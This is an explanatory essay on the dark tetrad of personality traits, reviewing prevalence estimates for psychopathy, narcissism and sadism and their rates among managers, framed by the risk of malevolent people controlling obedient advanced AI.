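# Dark personality traits and the risk of giving some humans the power of advanced AI

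## What are dark personality traits, and why do they matter for AI?

Dark personality traits are lasting tendencies to exploit or hurt others for one's own ends. Psychologists most often study four of them together as the "dark tetrad": psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism. Nearly everyone has these traits to a small degree, and a few people have them to a very high degree. They matter for AI because a system that did exactly what its controller wanted would amplify that person's values, and would be as useful to a cruel person as to a kind one.

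Researchers call an AI intent-aligned if it tries to do what the person directing it wants, whether or not that is good. Much work on AI safety aims at this property, since a powerful AI with goals of its own could be disastrous. But people also call an AI "aligned" if it follows ideal values. The podcast host Rob Wiblin has pointed out that the two meanings are very different, and that the first describes something like a good employee. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told Wiblin that he has in mind something in between, an AI that does what its user would have asked for if better informed. He thinks such an AI could still be dangerous. David Althaus, a researcher on long-term risks, quotes him in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* as saying that "some humans seriously do intend to do things that are really nasty", and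 that knowing more would not change their minds.

Amplification here means a large increase in an agent's power to realise its values. Most people's private wishes have little effect on the world because most people can't do much to fulfil them. An agent's wishes matter more as its power grows.

### Would some humans be bad drivers?

*An even deeper atheism*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), reaches the same worry from an argument about machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, holds that human value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by goals that don't inherit human morality in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. The reasoning is roughly that two sets of values can agree across all the familiar cases and still differ slightly. A very powerful optimiser searches a vastly larger space of possible worlds for the one that scores highest by its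 own standard. In that larger space the two sets of values no longer agree, so the best world by one standard may be worthless by the other. The usual example is a universe full of paperclips.

This argument can apply to humans as well as machines, and Carlsmith asks how many humans it covers. If the future needs a human heart in the driving seat, he writes, "Presumably some human hearts would be bad drivers, too? Like, I dunno, Stalin?" His much less sinister example compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. The two groups agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it.

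Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better with total power than an AI that maximizes paperclips, but he is wary of ranking people by what they would do as superintelligent dictators. He thinks much of the problem comes from imagining anyone in that position. People with different values live together now partly because, with checks and balances, they don't have to find out what each would do with total power. A reader of the essay added that ordinary population growth also fills the world with people who don't share one's values, and that it would be odd to call this a disaster. That seems right, and it suggests that differences in values are dangerous mainly where power is concentrated.

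Stalin is a different kind of example from the utilitarians. It is an open question whether two decent people would want incompatible things done with the galaxies, and the answer depends on how fragile value is. But we don't need a theory of extreme optimisation to expect trouble from a ruler who had his old comrades killed. The case for worrying about dark traits is therefore stronger than the general argument Carlsmith examines, though it applies to far fewer people.

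*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argued that Hitler, Mao and Stalin all showed strongly elevated dark traits, and asked what such people might do with transformative AI. Its proposals included better tests for these traits. It acknowledged that historians may see more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and that the evidence tying malevolent leaders to broader risks such as war and institutional decay is fairly weak. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later published a short profile, *Risks from malevolent actors*, which lists the problem as a possible priority and notes how little work exists on it. In 2024, Althaus and two co-authors published *What is malevolence?*, a long survey of how psychologists define and measure dark traits and how common the traits are. They knew of almost no published studies that approached the traits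 with the long-term future in mind, so they relied on research that psychologists had done for other reasons, mostly clinical and criminal.

### The four traits

Each trait has a typical behaviour, and *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* (Buckels, Williams and colleagues, 2023) lists several from earlier experiments.

Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with entitlement and a need for admiration. Of the four traits, it best predicts aggression after an insult. Machiavellianism is a strategic readiness to deceive and use others, and it best predicts how much effort people put into designing an online scam. Psychopathy consists of callousness, lack of guilt and manipulativeness, often with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. It is the only one of the four that predicts cheating when the risk is high. Sadism is pleasure in causing or watching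 others' suffering. In the laboratory, people high in "everyday" sadism, the kind found outside prisons and clinics, have put live bugs into a grinder. Sadism is also the only one of the four with a distinct link to working for the chance to hurt innocent people.

These results are averages from artificial tasks, such as using a bug grinder, which are very different from running a police state. But they do show that the four traits are distinct.

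Someone who scores high on one of these traits is nonetheless likely to score high on the others, partly because of the questionnaires. *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad* (Regehr, Williams and Buckels, 2025) points out that the traditional scales are deliberately broad, so scales for different traits overlap. Researchers built the newer Short Dark Tetrad to reduce this overlap. Its sadism scale includes the item "Watching a fist-fight excites me", and its psychopathy scale includes "People often say I'm out of control".

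The rest of the overlap seems to be real. Many psychologists attribute it to a common core, the dark factor or D, which they compare to the general factor of intelligence. A person high in D pursues their own interests while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others" (Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig, 2023, *On the (number of) aversive traits*), and holds beliefs that justify doing so. *Post-truth epistemic beliefs rooted in the Dark Factor of Personality* explains that these interests include power and pleasure as well as material gain.

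D includes justifying beliefs as well as a lack of empathy. Callousness alone would not account for traits such as entitlement, which depends largely on a belief in one's own superiority. The beliefs also make the traits harder to spot, because people who have them can think well of themselves. Althaus and his co-authors imagine a narcissist's inner monologue, in which the narcissist alone can save the world and everyone who disagrees is either stupid or immoral. Stalin repeatedly risked prison for communism before it had much chance of success, which they take as a sign that he partly believed in it.

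D also leaves out some parts of the dark traits. Horsten and colleagues gave 1,676 adults in Germany questionnaires on 16 aversive traits, estimated the common core from all of them, and then estimated it again from each of 63,002 smaller combinations. The core estimated from the dark tetrad alone had a high correlation with the full version, .85, but a typical set of four traits reached .90. This is probably because the tetrad includes narcissistic admiration, the self-promoting side of narcissism, which has comparatively little to do with harming anyone. Poor impulse control, a part of psychopathy, also falls largely outside D, because failing to plan ahead does not in itself wrong others.

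*Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* (2026) reports that some psychologists think low scores on an ordinary personality dimension, either Agreeableness or Honesty-Humility, explain what dark traits have in common better than a separate dark factor does. This dispute matters little for deciding who should control powerful AI, because both sides agree that the traits tend to occur together. A more serious limitation of D is that a single score can't distinguish people who disregard others' suffering from people who provoke it.

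### Traits, diagnoses and the two factors of psychopathy

Dark traits lie on a continuum, like height. Mild forms are common: plenty of people flatter their superiors or enjoy seeing a politician they dislike suffer a small mishap. "Malevolent person" is shorthand for someone very high on these traits, not a separate kind of person.

The point on the continuum at which someone is diagnosed is partly a matter of convention. The standard instrument for psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R. A trained assessor interviews the person, reviews their institutional files, and rates 20 items as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), for a total between 0 and 40. The usual cut-off is 30, but *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity*, a study of young violent offenders in Sweden, mentions a suggested European threshold of 25. A person who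 scores 27 would therefore count as a psychopath under the European threshold but not under the usual one. Estimates of how many adults are psychopaths differ almost fourfold, partly because researchers choose different cut-offs and, more importantly, different instruments.

Most of the PCL-R items fall into two groups, which *Rational, emotional, or both?* lists in full. Factor 1 describes how a person feels about and deals with others: superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow emotions, lack of empathy, and refusal to accept responsibility. Factor 2 describes a disorderly life, including impulsivity, irresponsibility, a lack of realistic long-term goals, poor control of behaviour, juvenile delinquency, and a varied criminal record.

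Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who are high on Factor 1 and low on Factor 2. Impulsive people tend to wreck their own plans, and many eventually get into trouble with the police. An equally callous person who can wait, plan and keep up appearances has no reason to see a therapist, may never face a court, and has a strong incentive to seem kind. Althaus and his co-authors find it somewhat reassuring that the two factors tend to occur together, because many callous people are then also impulsive, which makes it harder for them to gain power.

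The PCL-R is poorly suited to finding the exceptions. Factor 1 contributes at most 16 points and Factor 2 at most 20, according to *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders*. Even with full marks on the items outside both factors, someone with every Factor 1 feature and no Factor 2 features could therefore score at most 20, ten points below the usual cut-off. Similarly, clinicians normally diagnose narcissistic personality disorder only if the symptoms cause distress or get in the way of the person's life, which excludes contented and successful narcissists.

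Nobody knows how large this undiagnosed group is. Much of the research on psychopathy comes from prisons, where careful psychopaths are presumably scarce, and *What is malevolence?* lists the frequency of callousness without impulsivity among its open questions. The fear of patient, strategic psychopaths rests on a plausible argument about who gets caught, and little direct data supports it.

### Not caring and wanting harm

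Sadism is wanting others to suffer. Buckels and colleagues note that it requires callousness, which is not minding if they do. A person can be callous without being sadistic, though, and most of what psychologists measure as dark traits is closer to indifference than to cruelty.

Questionnaires don't always distinguish wanting to harm people from not being bothered by harming them. One item in a common short measure of D reads "Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable". The test's designers classify it under sadism, but a person who disagrees with it has reported only a lack of discomfort. Another item asks whether respondents would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. That is a wish for harm, but the designers classify it under a different trait.

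Experiments only partly separate these traits. Regehr and colleagues had participants choose between a smiling icon, which led to a pleasant picture, and a frowning icon, which led to an unpleasant one, such as an injury or an animal in pain. They offered between 0 and 50 points for choosing the frown. People high in sadism needed fewer points to choose it, but so did people high in psychopathy or Machiavellianism. When the researchers later measured viewing times, people high in sadism looked away sooner from the pleasant pictures but did not look longer at the unpleasant ones. The researchers concluded that dislike of the pleasant pictures had driven most of the choices, which is a slightly different motive from enjoying pain. The points could not be exchanged for anything and the victims appeared only in photographs, so it is unclear how far these results apply to people with real power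 over others.

Given enough power, a callous person and a sadistic one would bring about different futures. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin who has an obedient AI and can live indefinitely by copying his mind into a computer. They call this a lock-in, meaning that nobody can change the ruler or his values any more. A lock-in under any malevolent dictator would be an existential catastrophe, because no better future could follow. If the dictator were a sadist, it would also be a grave s-risk, because nobody would be left to restrain him.

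A ruler who is callous but not sadistic might have no desire for suffering for its own sake. Althaus thinks altruists could bargain with such a ruler. For instance, if training AI systems turned out to involve suffering, a selfish developer might accept payment to use a slightly less efficient but much gentler method. A sadist would be far harder to bargain with because suffering is part of what he wants.

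Indifference can still do enormous damage. The usual example is factory farming, where animals suffer even though few people who buy cheap meat want them to. Althaus himself says he probably worries about suffering as a by-product more than most people who work on s-risks do. Bargaining also requires the other side to have something to offer. Carlsmith makes this point about AI systems, saying we shouldn't be surprised to be treated poorly if agents indifferent to our welfare hold roughly all the power. The same applies to a callous human who no longer needs anybody.

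## How common are psychopathy, narcissism and sadism?

The chance that a callous or sadistic person ends up with great power depends partly on how many such people there are. Estimates range from about 0.6% to about 5% of adults for psychopathy, and from 1% to about 6% for narcissistic personality disorder. Much of this spread comes from researchers drawing the line between an unpleasant person and a disordered one in different places. There seems to be no good estimate for sadism.

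### Psychopathy

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, carried out what they believe was the first meta-analysis of the question. They found 15 usable studies, covering 16 samples and 11,497 adults, and estimated a pooled rate of 4.5% (95% interval 1.6% to 7.9%).

The samples behind that average had rates ranging from 0 to 21%, and an estimated 97% of the variation between studies was not due to chance (I² = 97%). When studies disagree this much, their average depends heavily on which kinds of study people happened to do, and doesn't measure one underlying rate.

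Most of the 16 samples did not come from the general public. Seven consisted of university students, three of people recruited through organisations, and six of people from the wider community. The pooled rate was 8.1% among students (interval 5.7 to 10.6), 1.9% in the community samples (0 to 5), and 12.9% in the organisational samples, which included only a small number of people. The community rate is the better guide to a typical adult, and it is less than half the overall rate.

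It isn't clear why students score so high. The researchers suggest that their field of study may matter, since business students score higher than psychology students on one psychopathy questionnaire. Being young could also raise their scores, because several items on these tests concern recklessness and a lack of plans.

The measured rate also varies with the test. Studies that used the PCL-R or its shorter version gave a pooled rate of 1.2% (0 to 3.7), while studies that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires, gave 5.4% (1.9 to 9.5). The effects of test and population are hard to separate with so few samples. In a statistical model that included both, the type of sample still made a clear difference, while the type of test narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

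One study in the meta-analysis deserves more weight than the others for estimating the rate of psychopathy in the general public. In *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population*, Coid, Yang and colleagues (2009) used the 12-item screening version of the PCL-R to assess 638 people aged 16 to 74 in homes across England, Wales and Scotland. They knew of no earlier survey that had measured psychopathy in a representative sample with a standard instrument. After weighting the sample, they estimated the rate at 0.6% (interval 0.2% to 1.6%), equivalent to about four of the 638 people.

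The British rate is low even though Coid and his colleagues used a lenient cut-off, counting anyone who scored 13 or more out of 24. Researchers who use the same test in prisons commonly require 18 for psychopathy and treat 13 as a sign of a milder, "subclinical" form.

### Why the test and the cut-off move the figure so much

Suppose that psychopathy scores follow a bell curve, as height roughly does. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. 6.7% of people score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, 2.3% more than 2, and 0.6% more than 2.5. In the same population, raising the cutoff for a "psychopath" by half a standard deviation therefore cuts the number of people who qualify by a factor of about three or four.

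Raising the cutoff by about two-thirds of a standard deviation on this curve lowers the rate from 5.4% to 1.2%. For men's height, that shift in the cutoff would be less than 5 centimetres. Two researchers could therefore agree almost completely about what a population is like and still publish rates that differ more than fourfold.

*Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) shows the same thing with real data. In the study, 682 people completed a general personality questionnaire that measures 30 narrow traits, such as modesty, altruism and self-discipline. The researchers then turned the main theories of psychopathy into six definitions to compare, each a pattern of trait scores at least one standard deviation above or below the average.

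Under most of these definitions, a person counted as a clinical psychopath if they had at least 75% of the relevant traits, and as a subclinical psychopath if they had at least 60%. The researchers chose these thresholds to match the usual PCL-R cut-off of 30 points out of 40 and the lower one of 25. About 0.55% of the sample (roughly 4 people) met the 75% threshold, and three times as many, about 1.65% (roughly 11 people), met the 60% threshold. About one person in six is at least one standard deviation from the average in a given direction on any single trait, but few people are that far out on most of the traits at once.

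The theories also differ in how they define psychopathy. The PCL-R gives considerable weight to crime and a disorderly life. Two newer models leave crime out of the definition, on the grounds that it is a possible result of psychopathy and not a part of it. They also include some traits that are often useful, such as fearlessness and resistance to stress. A calm, bold surgeon with no criminal record would score points on tests based on the newer models for qualities that hardly count on the PCL-R.

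*What is malevolence?* treats the 4.5% figure as more relevant to the long-term future than the 1.2%, because the PCL-R relies on criminal behaviour and the most dangerous people are likely to be those who never get convicted. That criticism is fair, but the other tests don't necessarily find the people the PCL-R misses. One of the most common questionnaires in the meta-analysis also has sections on antisocial behaviour and an unstable lifestyle, so some of the extra people it identifies may be reckless rather than coldly calculating. Much of the difference between 1.2% and 4.5% may also come from the students and office workers in the samples. The PCL-R figure is probably too low for this purpose, but nobody knows by how much, and 4.5% is not a corrected version of it.

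People can also lie on questionnaires or misjudge themselves. *What is malevolence?* gives this as a reason to think that rates from self-reports are too low.

### Narcissistic personality disorder

Clinicians diagnose narcissism with a checklist, which makes it easier to see how the rate depends on the definition. The American diagnostic manual lists nine symptoms: a grandiose sense of self-importance, fantasies of unlimited success or power, a belief that one is special, a need for excessive admiration, a sense of entitlement, exploiting others, a lack of empathy, envy, and arrogance. A person needs at least five to be diagnosed.

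The best-known estimates of narcissistic personality disorder come from a large US survey of alcohol use and mental health. The rate was 6.2% of adults when a diagnosis required five symptoms, at least one of which had to cause trouble in the person's social life or work. In a 2010 reanalysis, Trull and colleagues also applied a stricter rule, and the rate fell to 1.0% when every symptom counted towards the diagnosis had to cause distress or impairment.

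Interviewers spoke to 43,093 people in the survey's first round and to 34,653 of them again in the second. Only the second round covered narcissistic personality disorder, so 34,653 is the right sample size here. Gawda (2026), in *Narcissistic Personality Disorder*, gives that number, while *What is malevolence?* gives 43,093.

A man with six of the nine symptoms might find that his arrogance ended his marriage, but that his entitlement, fantasies of power and habit of using people have never caused him any difficulty. He would meet the looser rule, and so be counted in the 6.2%, but he would not meet the stricter rule that gives the 1.0%. More than four-fifths of the people who meet the looser rule fail the stricter one for the same reason.

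The strict rule is a poor guide to who might misuse power because it excludes narcissists who are contented and successful. The looser rule also excludes some of them, because it still requires one symptom that causes trouble. *What is malevolence?* notes that the rate would have been higher than 6.2% without that requirement.

However, people can count toward the 6.2% without being dangerous. Someone can reach five symptoms through envy, self-importance, fantasies of success, feeling special and needing admiration, without exploiting anyone or lacking empathy. The survey rates don't show how many of the people who qualified were like this.

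Pooled estimates depend on which rule is used for the surveys they include. A 2020 meta-analysis of personality disorders around the world, by Winsper and colleagues, estimated the prevalence of narcissistic personality disorder at 1.9%, with an interval from 0.1% to 5.6%. The US survey was their largest sample for this disorder, and according to *What is malevolence?* they entered it at 1.0%. Using 6.2% instead would have raised their average.

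Gawda reviewed the evidence again in June 2026 and found no sign that narcissistic personality disorder has become more common since the 1980s, despite a popular belief that it has. She had usable data on change over time only for the United States, so her conclusion applies mainly to that country. In her selection of larger studies, the rates range from zero, in Britain and in one American study, to 7.1% in Turkey, and they don't support the idea that individualistic cultures produce more narcissists. But the rates are hard to compare between countries, because the 4.0% she lists for China comes from people attending a counselling centre, and the 7.0% for Poland refers in her text to people with narcissistic traits.

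### Sadism

Sadism as a personality trait is not a recognised clinical disorder, so clinicians have no threshold for counting cases. (Sexual sadism disorder is recognised, but it concerns sexual preferences.) There appears to be no prevalence estimate from a representative sample. The available evidence consists of answers to single questions and behaviour in laboratories.

Over 37,000 people in more than 30 countries filled in a 16-item questionnaire on the dark factor. According to *What is malevolence?*, almost 17% agreed that they would make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them (6.4% strongly agreed and 10.3% agreed).

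*How and why aversive personality is expressed in political preferences* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2024), the source of the data, reports three studies of how dark personality relates to people's politics, with over 66,000 participants from 38 countries. The studies were not designed to estimate how common sadism is. The public data include weights to make each country's sample more representative of its population, but the 17% was calculated without them.

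Careless answers probably explain only part of the 17% agreement rate. Suppose that one respondent in ten ticked boxes at random. Two of the five boxes count as agreement, so random answers would account for about 4 of the 17 percentage points, and the rate among everyone else would still be 14%. Random ticking could explain the whole result only if more than 40% of respondents had done it. Jokers and people who agree with every statement are harder to rule out, because every one of them counts as agreeing. Some people who do have such wishes will not admit to them, which lowers the measured rate.

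A bigger problem is that it's unclear what the remaining people meant. The item says "some people", so someone who agrees may be thinking of a murderer or an abusive parent, and may take going to hell as a figure of speech. The item also doesn't mention pleasure, and the test's designers don't class it under sadism.

Other answers in the same data suggest that much of this is about particular enemies. While 17% of respondents would like to make some people suffer, only about 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, and about 11% disagreed that they find it hard to see someone suffer. So more than a quarter of that 17% did not disagree that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. In addition, 21% of respondents said they would take a punch if someone they disliked would receive two, which is also a wish to harm a particular person, even if it means being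 hurt oneself.

The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running national survey, has a similar question about revenge. In 2021, about 12% of participants leaned towards agreeing that they take revenge after a serious wrong. A ruler this vengeful could do great damage if they had many enemies. But vengefulness differs from enjoying others' suffering for its own sake, because it depends on a grievance.

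Fewer people score high on a whole questionnaire than agree with its most dramatic item. More than two million people have taken a test on a public website run by the researchers behind the dark factor. About 3% of test-takers score at least 4 out of 5, which is what someone would score by giving the "dark" answer to every question without ever choosing the strongest option. These people chose to take a test of their own dark side, so they are an unusual sample, and nobody knows whether this makes the 3% too high or too low.

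### Everyday sadism in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people who report sadistic tastes act on them. The best known are by Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013). In one, they told 71 participants that the study was about tolerance for difficult jobs and let each choose one of four: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or putting up with pain from ice water.

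Those who chose to kill bugs got a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups, each labelled with a name, such as Muffin. They had to drop the bugs into the grinder, force down the lid and grind them up. A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe, but the machine made a convincing crunching noise.

About 27% of the participants chose to kill bugs, another 27% chose to assist, 34% chose cleaning toilets and 13% chose the ice water. Those who chose killing had the highest average scores on a sadism questionnaire. The link held after the researchers controlled for the other dark traits, fear of bugs and sensitivity to disgust. Among those who chose killing, people with higher sadism scores reported more pleasure.

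The experiment shows that the questionnaire predicts which task people choose, but the 27% figure doesn't measure how many people are sadists. All four options were unpleasant, and many people who take no pleasure in killing insects would rather do it than scrub a stranger's toilet.

In a second experiment, participants played a game against an opponent they believed was human. They could punish him with blasts of loud noise, and he never retaliated. When this took no effort, people high in several of the dark traits blasted him. In another version, participants had to complete a dull task before each blast, and only those high in sadism were willing to do the task.

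Later experiments support the main finding, though they are not exact repeats. *Sadism and aggressive behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with 2,255 people. Those higher in sadism were more aggressive both to people who had provoked them and to people who had not. They also enjoyed the aggression more, but only if they thought the victim had suffered. Afterwards they tended to feel worse than before.

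Circumstances also affect whether people act cruelly. In *On the relation of boredom and sadistic aggression*, Pfattheicher and colleagues (2021) deliberately bored some participants, then gave them a chance to shred maggots in a coffee grinder or to destroy other people's pay. Boredom made cruelty more common, but when people had several other things they could do, it had this effect only on those already high in sadism. It made even people low in sadism crueller when they had no alternative. This makes it hard to give a fixed percentage of sadists, because the number of people who behave cruelly depends on what else there is to do.

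People high in other dark traits also blasted their opponent with noise when it took no effort, so cruelty in the laboratory is not always a sign of sadism. Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that some ordinary people enjoy hurting others and will go out of their way to do it. They don't show how many such people there are, or whether those who blast a stranger with noise would want to do anything worse.

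### Differences between men and women, and between countries

Men score higher on dark traits in most studies. In the 2021 meta-analysis, the pooled rate of psychopathy was 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women. Only six of the studies gave usable figures by sex, and the intervals are wide (1.6 to 15.8 for men and 0.5 to 5.9 for women). The ratio of male to female rates is smaller in prisons, where about 15 to 25% of men and 10 to 12% of women have psychopathy, according to the meta-analysis.

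This sex difference also appears outside rich Western countries. *Structure of Dark Triad Dirty Dozen Across Eight World Regions* reports results from 11,488 people who took a short questionnaire on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Men scored higher than women on all three traits in every region, except for psychopathy in Asia. The Spanish study found no significant difference between the sexes, but it had only about four clinical cases, so it was very unlikely to detect one.

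If the pooled rates are right, nearly three-quarters of psychopaths are men. Sex is still a poor guide to whether a particular person is a psychopath, because at those rates more than nine in ten men are not, and a woman in power could be one.

Differences between countries are harder to judge. The meta-analysis found no effect of country on rates of psychopathy, but it had only 16 samples, all from seven Western countries. *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries* (Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues, 2025) looked at dark traits more broadly and linked higher levels to earlier corruption, inequality, poverty and violence. If that link is causal, a rate measured in British households may be too low for a country that has just had a civil war.

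### Which figures matter for people who could gain power

The table collects the main estimates. Brackets give 95% intervals where the researchers reported them.

| Trait | Test or rule | Who took part | Estimate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychopathy | All tests | All 16 samples | 4.5% (1.6–7.9) | 2021 meta-analysis |
| Psychopathy | PCL-R or its short version | Adults outside prisons and clinics | 1.2% (0–3.7) | 2021 meta-analysis |
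| Psychopathy | Other tests | Adults outside prisons and clinics | 5.4% (1.9–9.5) | 2021 meta-analysis |
| Psychopathy | All tests | Community samples | 1.9% (0–5) | 2021 meta-analysis |
| Psychopathy | All tests | University students | 8.1% (5.7–10.6) | 2021 meta-analysis |
| Psychopathy | Short PCL-R, cut-off 13 | British households | 0.6% (0.2–1.6) | Coid and colleagues |
| Psychopathy | Personality questionnaire, clinical | Spanish adults | about 0.55% | Sanz-García and colleagues |
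| Psychopathy | Personality questionnaire, subclinical | Spanish adults | about 1.65% | Sanz-García and colleagues |
| Narcissistic personality disorder | At least one symptom causes trouble | US adults | 6.2% | *What is malevolence?* |
| Narcissistic personality disorder | Every counted symptom causes trouble | US adults | 1.0% | *What is malevolence?* |
| Narcissistic personality disorder | Pooled studies | Adults in many countries | 1.9% (0.1–5.6) | Winsper and colleagues |
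| Wish to make some people suffer | One questionnaire item | Over 37,000 people, unweighted | about 17% | *What is malevolence?* |
| Dark factor | Average answer of 4 or more out of 5 | Visitors to a website | about 3% | *What is malevolence?* |

People who could gain control of powerful AI will mostly be healthy, organised adults with no criminal record. The PCL-R figures are a poor guide to this group, and the 8.1% for students is weak evidence about fifty-year-olds. For narcissism, the most relevant people are those who have the symptoms but suffer little from them, so the 6.2% figure is more useful than the 1.0%, although it includes many people who are merely vain.

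The dark factor score may be the best measure in principle, since it largely leaves out poor impulse control and focuses on disregard for others. But the 3% figure comes from people who sought out the test, and the cutoff of 4 out of 5 is arbitrary, as any cutoff would be. A reasonable rough guess seems to be that 1 to 5% of people have worrying levels of dark traits. The share who would enjoy others' suffering is presumably smaller, but there is no good estimate of it.

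Even a 1 to 5% chance of malevolence would be serious if one person controlled a very powerful AI, given what they could do with it. That range assumes we know nothing about how the person gained control. If ten people drawn at random shared control, the chance that at least one was malevolent would be between about 10% and 40%. Unlike a sole ruler, though, that person would have nine others who could restrain them.

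These calculations assume that power goes to people at random. *What is malevolence?* points out that most of the data come from Western democracies, and that some political systems may select for ruthlessness so strongly that the rate in the population barely matters. For example, a regime that promotes its most cruel officials needs only a few such people to choose from.

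## Are these traits more common among leaders?

These traits are probably more common among leaders, but by less than newspapers suggest. Narcissism and psychopathy seem to slightly help people become leaders, but on average they don't help them lead well. The popular claim that one executive in five is a psychopath comes from a survey of purchasing staff that used a lenient cut-off. Politicians are harder to study, because most of the evidence about presidents and autocrats consists of other people's opinions of them. Even a slight advantage could matter at the very top, where selection is most severe.

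### Managers and executives

Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, used the PCL-R to assess 203 people whom seven American companies had picked for management development programmes. Most were already managers, and the group included 51 vice-presidents and 21 people who ran a company or a division. Babiak, who was working for the companies as a consultant, rated everyone himself, using interviews, his observations of them at work, and conversations with their bosses, colleagues and subordinates.

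Eight of the 203 (3.9%) scored 30 or more, the usual cut-off for psychopathy. That is about three times the 1.2% rate in PCL-R studies of adults outside prisons and clinics. But the estimate rests on only eight cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%.

Most of the managers had few or no psychopathic traits. The average score was 3.6 out of 40, and four-fifths of the sample scored between 0 and 3. Babiak and his colleagues converted the scores to the scale of the shorter test to compare them with an American community sample. The managers' average was slightly lower than the community's, but 3% of the managers reached the cut-off for psychopathy, against 0.2% of the community sample. The higher rate therefore came from a handful of managers with extreme scores, rather than from greater callousness among managers in general.

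The 3.9% also depends on how Babiak handled two items, criminal versatility and breaking the terms of a conditional release. He left them out because they didn't apply to managers, and scaled scores on the other 18 items to the full 40-point range. This is standard procedure, but it multiplies each score by about 1.11, so that 27 points become 30. People without criminal records would presumably have scored 0 on both items. If those zeros had counted, only the three highest scorers would have reached 30, and the rate would have been about 1.5%. Either method is defensible. Counting the zeros would lower the scores of psychopaths who had avoided being caught, while scaling assumes that managers would have had as much of a criminal record as their other scores suggest.

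Another weakness is that Babiak did all the ratings himself, though he discussed some of them with Robert Hare, who designed the test. Babiak knew a good deal about each person's reputation, and the companies knew he was interested in problem employees. A second rater who had never met the managers' colleagues might have scored them differently.

Psychopathy scores were no higher among vice-presidents than among junior managers, although they should have been if psychopathy helped people to get promoted. The correlation between score and rank was .02, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Scores were also unrelated to whether the company saw someone as having high potential. However, everyone in the sample had already been chosen once, so the study can't show whether psychopathy helped them to be chosen. By contrast, *Leaders without ethics in global business* (Boddy,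 Ladyshewsky and Galvin, 2010) argued from a sample of 346 white-collar workers that corporate psychopaths are more common at senior levels.

In Babiak's study, colleagues and bosses rated people with higher scores better for communication (a correlation of .33), strategic thinking (.30) and creativity (.27). They rated them much worse as team players (−.71) and for management style (−.49), and bosses gave them poorer performance appraisals (−.41). Even so, at least six of the nine people who scored 25 or more were managers, directors or vice-presidents.

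Part of this pattern could be circular, since Babiak had talked to some of the people whose opinions went into the appraisals. But the companies collected the appraisals separately, and circularity doesn't easily explain the good ratings for communication.

Larger surveys of occupations rely on volunteers. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* mentions an online survey of 5,400 people by the psychologist Kevin Dutton, in which chief executives, lawyers, surgeons, priests and chefs had some of the highest scores on a psychopathy questionnaire. In another online survey, with more than 3,000 valid responses, managers scored higher than non-managers. Neither survey gives a rate of psychopathy, and the chief executives who volunteer for an online personality test may not be typical.

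### Where "one in five" came from

The meta-analysis of psychopathy in the general population found a pooled rate of 12.9% for organisations, but this is not a reliable estimate of the rate among business leaders. It comes from three studies with 668 people in total, and its 95% interval runs from 3.2% to 24.7%.

Only Babiak's sample consisted of people whom companies had picked for management development. Another sample came from an Australian advertising agency, where 48% of the 204 participants were low-level employees, 42% were mid-level managers and fewer than 10% were senior managers. The third consisted of 261 purchasing and supply professionals who belonged to an Australian organisation. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* also shows that each study defined psychopathy differently. Babiak used the PCL-R, and the other two studies each used a different self-report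 questionnaire.

The claim that one in five executives is a psychopath comes from a study of 261 purchasing professionals by Nathan Brooks, then a doctoral student, and his colleagues. The Australian Psychological Society publicised the research in 2016, describing the participants as supply chain management professionals and reporting that 21% had clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits. CBS News' *Where the psychopaths are* called them "261 senior U.S. executives" and reported that as many as one in five corporate executives are psychopaths. The article contrasted this with a rate of one in a hundred in the general population and likened it to the rate in prisons.

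Those comparisons are unfair because the study used a low cut-off. It counted anyone who scored at least 65T on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire. T-scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so 65T is 1.5 standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, 6.7% of ordinary people score that high, so the rate among the purchasing professionals was about three times the ordinary rate, not twenty times. The prison figures come from a different test, the PCL-R, which has a much stricter cut-off.

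Boldness also raises scores on the questionnaire, and many people who negotiate contracts for a living are probably bold without being callous. The sample appears in *Problem personalities in the workplace*, a chapter in which Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues set out to develop a new questionnaire for use in business rather than to estimate how common psychopathy is.

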